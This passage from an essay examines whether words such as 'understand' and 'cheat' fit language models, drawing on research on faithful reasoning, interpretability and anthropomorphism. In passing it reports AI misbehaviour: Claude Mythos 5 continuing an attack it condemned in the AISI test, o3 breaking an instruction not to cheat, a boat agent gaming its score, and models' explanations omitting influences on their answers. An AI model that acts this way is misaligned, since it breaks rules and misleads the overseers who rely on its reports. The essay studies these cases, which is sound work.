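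The objection is a sound criticism of the score but not of the editing experiments, because changing the model's state and watching its answer is an independent check. Šekrst and Geld agree, and propose making such checks routine. Researchers would edit only the part of a description that says what a state does, shift the model's state in the resulting direction, and see whether the model behaves as the new wording predicts.

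Autoencoders have also had mixed results on planted hints. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square next to the right option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to check whether it had caused the mistake. A second model then tried to identify the cause from the autoencoder's description alone. Its accuracy improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but neither further training nor a better design helped.

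Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a model's internal state on one occasion may contain little information about whether a hint caused its answer, because that depends on what the model would have done without the hint. The autoencoder's descriptions can still reveal things a model does not report. For example, Qwen3-8B was usually better at working out an essay writer's native language from those descriptions than from the essay itself.

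### What reasoning text does to readers

Reasoning text can also affect what people believe about a model, whether or not the text is faithful. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that such text makes a program seem to deliberate. They do not think this appearance alone makes people defer to the program, since nobody asks just any thinking person to calculate a drug dose. People defer when they also believe that the program knows more than they do. They may then commit the "fallacy of composition", assuming that a model that does one task well is competent at related ones.

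They present an argument with no experiment of their own, and they assume that models do not understand language, which is part of what is in dispute. Some of the studies they cite are more direct evidence. In one, when an AI system's explanation contradicted known medical facts, some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on skin diagnoses, people without medical training were more likely to follow wrong advice when it came with explanations, while experienced doctors resisted it better.

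Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, tested the effect of visible "thinking" on 234 people. Each person told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a difficult feeling, and got short advice. Before the advice, one group saw five seconds of text about the chatbot's expertise, another saw text about its wish to be supportive, and a third saw none. The chatbot generated its advice from the same instructions in all three groups.

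| Text shown before the advice | Understanding and trust (0–100) | Competence (1–7) | Warmth (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About expertise | 71.6 | 5.58 | 4.22 |
| About support | 65.4 | 5.29 | 4.71 |
| None | 61.7 | 5.19 | 4.01 |

The expertise text raised ratings of understanding and trust, and the supportive text raised ratings of warmth. The differences in competence ratings were small enough to be chance. The scale combines trust with understanding of the user's goals, needs and intentions, so the result doesn't show that people thought the chatbot understood its subject. The groups that saw text also had to wait while it was on screen, and several people took the pause as a sign of care.

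The text was a sentence or two about the chatbot's values and intentions that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write. Although it was not a record of reasoning, one participant wrote, "I appreciated seeing the chatbot's thought process in formulating the answer".

Some researchers also assume that a model's written reasoning is a true account of its process. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from 2024 and 2025. It classified 217 of them as having a method or safety argument that depended on this assumption. The share was higher among medical papers, at 14 of 35.

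### People give reasons they did not act on

People's explanations of their own behavior have the same weakness. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked why they did something, they infer a likely reason from the situation and from general beliefs about how people decide. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone sincerely gives an invented reason.

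In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the pictures before asking people to explain their choice. Many did not notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. In another case, surgeons had separated the two halves of a patient's brain. Researchers showed a chicken claw to the half that controls speech and a snow scene to the other half. The patient's left hand pointed to a shovel, which fits the snow. When asked why, the patient said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

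Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individual people's explanations with effects measured across groups, and that this comparison cannot show what any one person was able to know. The hint test largely avoids this problem because researchers can give the same model the same question with and without the hint.

The psychologists Ericsson and Simon argued that people can reliably report what they are attending to during a task, but have to infer why they did something. In a review of 94 studies, Fox and colleagues found that simply thinking aloud had no detectable effect on people's accuracy, on average. Writing out its reasoning, however, often changes how well a model performs. The comparison with thinking aloud is therefore imperfect, and in one respect it favours the model, because the written reasoning may be part of how it reaches an answer. Claude's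 account of its addition came after the answer, so it is closer to the explanations that Ericsson and Simon distrusted.

Barez and colleagues consider whether it is unfair to expect more of models than of people. They reply that people's accounts can be checked against documents and other evidence, and that researchers may look inside a model in a way that nobody may look inside a person. These are good reasons to test a model's explanations before relying on them, but a failed test does not prove dishonesty or ignorance. The patient with the shovel was not lying, and he knew what shovels and chickens were. A model that leaves out a hint that influenced its answer has given an incomplete explanation. To call it a lie, researchers would also need evidence that the model represented the hint's influence while it was writing something else.

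## The dispute over using words such as "understand" for models

Words such as "lie", "cheat" and "understand" suggest that a model has something like a mind. Some researchers think these words should not be used to describe a program, some apply them literally, and others see no point in asking whether they apply. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) attribute the dispute to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which helps explain why new experiments seldom settle it.

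### The case against mental words

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned AI researchers against giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND, GOAL and KNOW. Programmers name the parts of a program to remind themselves what each part is for. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics" because the researchers had no evidence that they applied, according to Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics*. He suggested giving the part a meaningless name such as G0034 and seeing whether its behaviour alone would convince anybody that it understood.

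Replacing a suggestive name with a meaningless one is still a good test. If we rename the horse classifier's "horse" score G0034, we are left with a sum that goes up when a picture contains a copyright tag. Researchers who trace circuits also risk being misled by a name when they label a group of internal features "preeclampsia", but they can check the label by intervening. Suppressing those features changed Claude's answer, and would have done so whatever the researchers had called them.

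In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that this was one part of a wider critique that also covered the models' scale and the origins of their data. Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the point about meaning in 2020 with an imaginary octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns which messages usually follow which. It can imitate one of the islanders in small talk, but it cannot help when the other islander asks how to fight off a bear, because it knows nothing about the things the messages describe.

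The taxi model is a partial answer to the octopus argument, because it shows that training on symbols alone can produce a map of what the symbols describe. Critics can reply that the map would fit any city with the same layout, and that nothing in the model connects the map to real streets.

Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that the parrot metaphor suited early language models but not those that reason at length. A reasoning model can write out an attempt, find a mistake in it and use the result, whereas a parrot learns nothing from its own utterances. They also worry that people who accept the metaphor will underestimate the models' risks, but they still deny that the models understand in a demanding sense. Their argument is strongest for problems too long to solve in a single pass, where the written steps are part of the calculation.

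Murray Shanahan argued in 2024 that when a user asks a model who first walked on the Moon, the model is really answering a different question, about which words are likely to come next in text of that kind. He asked researchers to be more precise and to find new metaphors. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple training objective does not imply simple processing. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, but it has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. Similarly, a network may become better at predicting the next word by developing a method for adding numbers.

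Watson (2019), in *The Rhetoric and Reality of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence*, objects to mental words mainly because of their effect on people. Watson calls neural networks brittle, inefficient and myopic. "Myopic" refers to a classifier that became more confident about a photograph of Kim Kardashian after someone swapped her mouth and one eye. We usually regard a person with a record of accurate judgments as trustworthy and responsible too. According to Watson, people make the same assumption about a machine that has only shown accuracy, and may then let it decide criminal sentences or medical care. The technical criticisms concern the image classifiers of the time and do not describe current systems well, but the argument about responsibility does not depend on those criticisms.

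### Predicting a system by its beliefs and goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended mental words on the grounds that they help people predict behavior. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes his "intentional stance" as the strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals. An observer works out what a rational agent with those goals would do and expects the system to do it. Anyone who treats AlphaZero as wanting to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen, without knowing any of its weights.

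Predictions of this kind depend on the observer assigning the right goals. An observer who assumed that the CoastRunners boat wanted to finish the race would have been wrong, while one who assumed that it wanted points could have predicted the circling. The stance works less well for Claude Mythos 5, which continued an attack that it condemned in its answers to direct questions. Saying that it must have cared more about completing the task explains its behavior only if that also predicts what the model will do in an untested situation.

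Some philosophers say that certain AI systems can literally have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act and that store their goals as ordinary sentences. It concludes that many standard theories of belief and desire imply that these agents can have both. One exception is the theory that defines mental states by the roles scientific psychology finds for them, because language agents are built so differently from people.

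Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go furthest. They defend the view that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", in words that *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that they take no position on whether it is conscious. Much of their case consists of exposing bad arguments on the other side:

- People often say that a language model is "just autocomplete". Cappelen and Dever compare this to saying that a hundred-dollar bill is just linen and cotton. The description of the material is correct, but the word "just" needs an argument of its own. A sceptic would have to show that text prediction explains everything the model does, and nobody has shown that.
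- People also infer from strange mistakes that a model has no mind. But children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts. Aliens with perfect memories could use the same reasoning to conclude that humans have no minds, because we can't recall what happened 742 days ago.

Cappelen and Dever base their argument that ChatGPT has a mind on ordinary observation. They say that when somebody asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it plainly understands the question. They then argue that mental states come in networks, so a system that understands questions also has beliefs and goals. They reject the suggestion that people who say ChatGPT understands are speaking loosely or pretending.

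Observers may be wrong when they say that a model understands. In the 1960s, users credited a simple chatbot called ELIZA with understanding and empathy. Cappelen and Dever reply that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but lasts with a modern model. Freire and colleagues object that a better performance might only strengthen the illusion. The GPT-2 model that classified film reviews supports this objection, because an observer who saw only the reviews where actors' names helped the model would have said that it understood them. Cappelen and Dever hold that looking inside a model cannot reveal its mental states, but in this case it did show that part of the apparent understanding was a reaction to names.

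### Ignoring the question, or choosing words case by case

Queloz and Beckmann use "indifferentists" for people who think only the outputs matter. On the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), a critic complained that professional philosophers keep asking who would care how a cure for cancer was discovered, so long as it worked. The critic thought this betrayed the purpose of philosophy. But the indifferentists have a point about a cure that has passed its trials or a proof that Lean has checked, because these results have been tested without relying on the model. Indifference is much riskier when people have to act on an answer before they can check it.

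Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, accept that human analogies have produced useful ideas, such as asking a model to reason step by step, but object to using them by default. To measure how common such language is, they had a language model judge whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of a phrase such as "the model". They counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence met this test. Among papers that mention large language models, the share rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. The rise is more informative than the level, because a single sentence is enough for an abstract to count and a human pronoun might fit for reasons other than a mental word.

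They argue that human analogies also limit what researchers try. For instance, developers usually split text into pieces that resemble words, although models that process raw bytes can cope better with spelling errors. A model may not need to reason in sentences either. Some experimental models feed their internal state back into themselves without turning it into words. That may improve results, but it would also remove text that people can read to see what a model is planning. So a humanlike method can be preferable even when another one scores better.

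### Anthropocentric bias in detail

Millière and Rathkopf, whose paper appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2026, think that critics of anthropomorphism often make the opposite mistake. When a model succeeds, researchers readily ask whether it used a trick. When it fails, they seldom ask whether something other than a missing ability got in the way. Millière and Rathkopf call this "auxiliary oversight", and they describe three sorts of obstacle:

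- **Extra demands in the task.** Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence is better English also tests its ability to answer questions about grammar. When they simply compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences, the results were often better.
- **Too little computation.** One experimental model can repeat an internal calculation before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about somebody who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. With few repetitions it preferred "jars", and with more it preferred "glow sticks".
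- **Interference.** A network can contain a general method while another mechanism spoils its answers, as memorised sums did in the small network that learned modular addition.

Unequal test conditions can make models seem less capable than people. In one study, people did better than models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had seen.

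Researchers can excuse any failure by blaming an obstacle other than the ability being tested. In one kind of puzzle, a change to one string of letters has to be repeated on another, so if ABC becomes ABD, MNO should become MNP. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models did as well as the average person. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the order of the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's group replied that the new version required counting, which models did badly without extra tools. This defence is fair only if the models succeed when researchers remove the counting or give them a tool for it. Otherwise, the models may have failed because they can't draw the analogy.

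The other form of bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism", is dismissing a model's ability because its method differs from the human one, even when the method is general. They consider the objection that human thought must be the standard because it is the only undisputed example of thinking in language. They answer that it is a reasonable place to start looking but should not be a requirement. If the definition of an ability requires brain cells, no experiment could find that ability in a computer.

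Judging a method by its results works well for addition, where anyone can check the sums. It works less well for words whose meaning includes a particular process. Someone who says "I understand how you feel" is usually claiming to have felt something similar, and a model would not make that claim true by accurately predicting what the other person will do next.

### Does the word come back under another name?

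Queloz and Beckmann argue that people who use AI for serious decisions cannot avoid the question of understanding. In their example, a doctor asks a model about a puzzling case and gets an unexpected diagnosis. She has to decide how far to trust it, and she tries to do so without asking whether the model understood the disease:

1. She describes the model as a series of multiplications that produces probabilities for words. The description is correct, but it fits a good diagnosis and an absurd one equally well.
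2. She calls the process pattern-matching. She now has to separate patterns that follow the causes of the disease from patterns in the wording, which is very nearly the difference between understanding and parroting.
3. She looks at the model's record, say 95% on a medical benchmark. A model can earn that score with shortcuts, and her patient's case is unusual. She would need its record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what the patient has, and that is what she is trying to find out.
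4. She asks about the process behind the answer. Would the diagnosis change if the causes were different? Does it survive rewording, and does it fit what the model says about treatment? Philosophers have proposed each of these as a mark of understanding.

They conclude that any vocabulary good enough for the doctor's purpose brings back the concept of understanding "in all but name", and they call this the reintroduction argument.

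An alternative to "understands" is "reliable", which is enough for much everyday work. People use a spam filter without asking whether it understands email, and doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. In these examples, the new cases resemble the tested ones. The doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis also needs to know which cases the model is reliable on, and she can't work that out without considering what its answers depend on. But if a good laboratory test exists, she can check the diagnosis herself and act on the result whatever she thinks of the model.

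The argument is a good reply to the indifferentists because it shows that we need to distinguish sound methods from superficial ones, but it doesn't show that we need the word "understand" to do so. Queloz and Beckmann's own definition relies on "sound circuitry", which contains no mental word. A critic of mental words could adopt that phrase and avoid the assumptions that come with "understand", such as that whoever can explain a method can also use it.

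### What their definition requires

By Queloz and Beckmann's standard, a model understands a case if sound circuitry for it is present, correctly applied and in control of the answer, and if the match between the circuitry and its subject is no accident. They separate the depth of understanding, which is how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its hold, which is how reliably the circuitry determines what the model does. The taxi model trained on random walks had a good map with a weak hold, while a model that always applies a crude rule has a shallow understanding with a firm hold. Both get some answers wrong, and we cannot tell them apart by score alone.

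The definition allows a model to use several mechanisms for one task, because language models often do. Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could carry out a task alone, discouraging the search from reusing earlier finds. They kept finding different sets with little overlap. Queloz and Beckmann describe two errors that people make if they expect a single mechanism:

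- **The localisation fallacy.** Researchers find a sound circuit that a model uses for a task. In other cases the circuit is inactive, and they conclude that the model doesn't understand those cases. But a different sound circuit may be doing the work.
- **The heuristic exclusion fallacy.** Researchers find that an answer depends partly on a crude rule and conclude that there is no understanding behind it. The inference is often right for a pupil who adds whenever a problem contains the word "more". It is wrong for Claude's addition, where a rough estimate and an exact last digit together give the correct sum.

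These are real errors, but avoiding them makes it hard to show that a model does not understand something. If one circuit is inactive, there may be another that nobody has found, and a crude rule may be part of a sound combination. Claims of understanding need to be falsifiable, and one test is to remove the crude rule. GPT-2 classified ordinary film reviews about as well without the attention heads that responded to actors' names, so those heads were not part of a sound method. By contrast, when researchers altered one of Claude's last-digit features, the sum came out wrong. The test can mislead when other parts of the network compensate for the removed part, which happens in language models.

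### Applying the definition to very large models

Most of the evidence for sound circuitry comes from small or medium-sized models and from single prompts. Tracing worked on only a minority of prompts even for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and nobody can trace everything a much larger model does on a long task.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that a claim about one kind of task doesn't require a full map of the network. They note that such circuitry has formed in small models, and cite research suggesting that larger models tend to generalise better. When a model's internals can't be inspected, they suggest testing it on new and difficult cases, rewording questions in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, and making changes that should. They add that developers increasingly publish evidence about internal features when they release a model.

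This is sensible advice, but it changes what the word means in practice. If tests like these are the only evidence, "the model understands" means that it succeeds across varied and unfamiliar cases, which is a demanding form of reliability. The claim about circuitry is then a guess about why it succeeds. It may be a good guess, but the fact that a small network can learn a general method for addition is weak evidence about how a large one diagnoses a rare disease.

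Control over the output may be the hardest condition to check. Venhoff and colleagues, whose work Queloz and Beckmann describe, found that the moves a reasoning model makes, such as planning and backtracking, were already present in the model it came from. A simple program that chose which move to activate next closed most of the gap between the two models. The earlier model had the abilities but did not reliably use them at the right time, a problem that testing each ability alone would have missed.

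### Why "cheated" needs separate treatment

The doctor needs to know how the model reached its diagnosis, but she doesn't need to blame it. Both "understood" and "cheated" describe a method and how far it can be trusted, but "cheated" also implies that somebody knew a rule, broke it for an advantage and deserves blame. The reintroduction argument therefore supports only part of what "cheated" means. A developer deciding whether a stricter prompt will help needs to know whether the model received a rule and whether the rule affects its behaviour, but not whether the model deserves blame.

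Blame can also fall on the wrong party. Watson argues that an algorithm can cause an outcome without being morally responsible for it, and that people who hand a decision to a machine keep their responsibility. If we say that the horse classifier cheated, we draw attention away from the researchers who assembled the photographs and did not notice the tags. Similarly, the designers of the boat experiment chose to reward points, and people decided to leave internet access on and safeguards off in the AISI test. Those decisions do not make Mythos 5's conduct less serious, and developers can correct, restrict or withdraw a model without settling whether it deserves blame.

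### Plainer wording and its costs

Lin recommends describing what a system can do in functional terms. For example, publishers' policies have stated that language models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. Lin would ask instead which creative or critical tasks are at issue and how reliably a particular system does them. The same approach gives several replacements for "understood" and "cheated":

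| Usual word | Plainer wording | A case it fits | What the plainer wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood | Got 77% of these reviews right | GPT-2 on film reviews | How it did so, and what will happen with different reviews |
| Understood | Is reliable on cases like these | The network that predicts sex from the retina | Why it succeeds, and where the reliability will end |
| Understood | Uses a method that works for every pair of these numbers | The small network that adds modulo 113 | Whether it could recognise when a sum is needed |
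| Understood | Reached the answer through the disease | Claude's preeclampsia diagnosis | The suggestion that it also knows why the disease has those symptoms |
| Cheated | Relied on a shortcut | The horse classifier | Disapproval, which the classifier had done nothing to earn |
| Cheated | Exploited the scoring | The CoastRunners boat | Whether any rule forbade it |
| Cheated | Broke an instruction it had received | o3 when METR told it not to cheat | Whether it took the instruction into account, and how serious the breach was |

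These phrases are not entirely neutral either. Freire and colleagues observe that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb alone can make readers imagine a speaker with intentions. "Relied on" and "exploited" have some of the same effect, but avoiding every such verb would produce sentences that few people could follow. The longer phrases at least make claims that readers can test, such as that o3 received the instruction, whereas there is no comparable way to test whether "cheat" is the right word for what it did.
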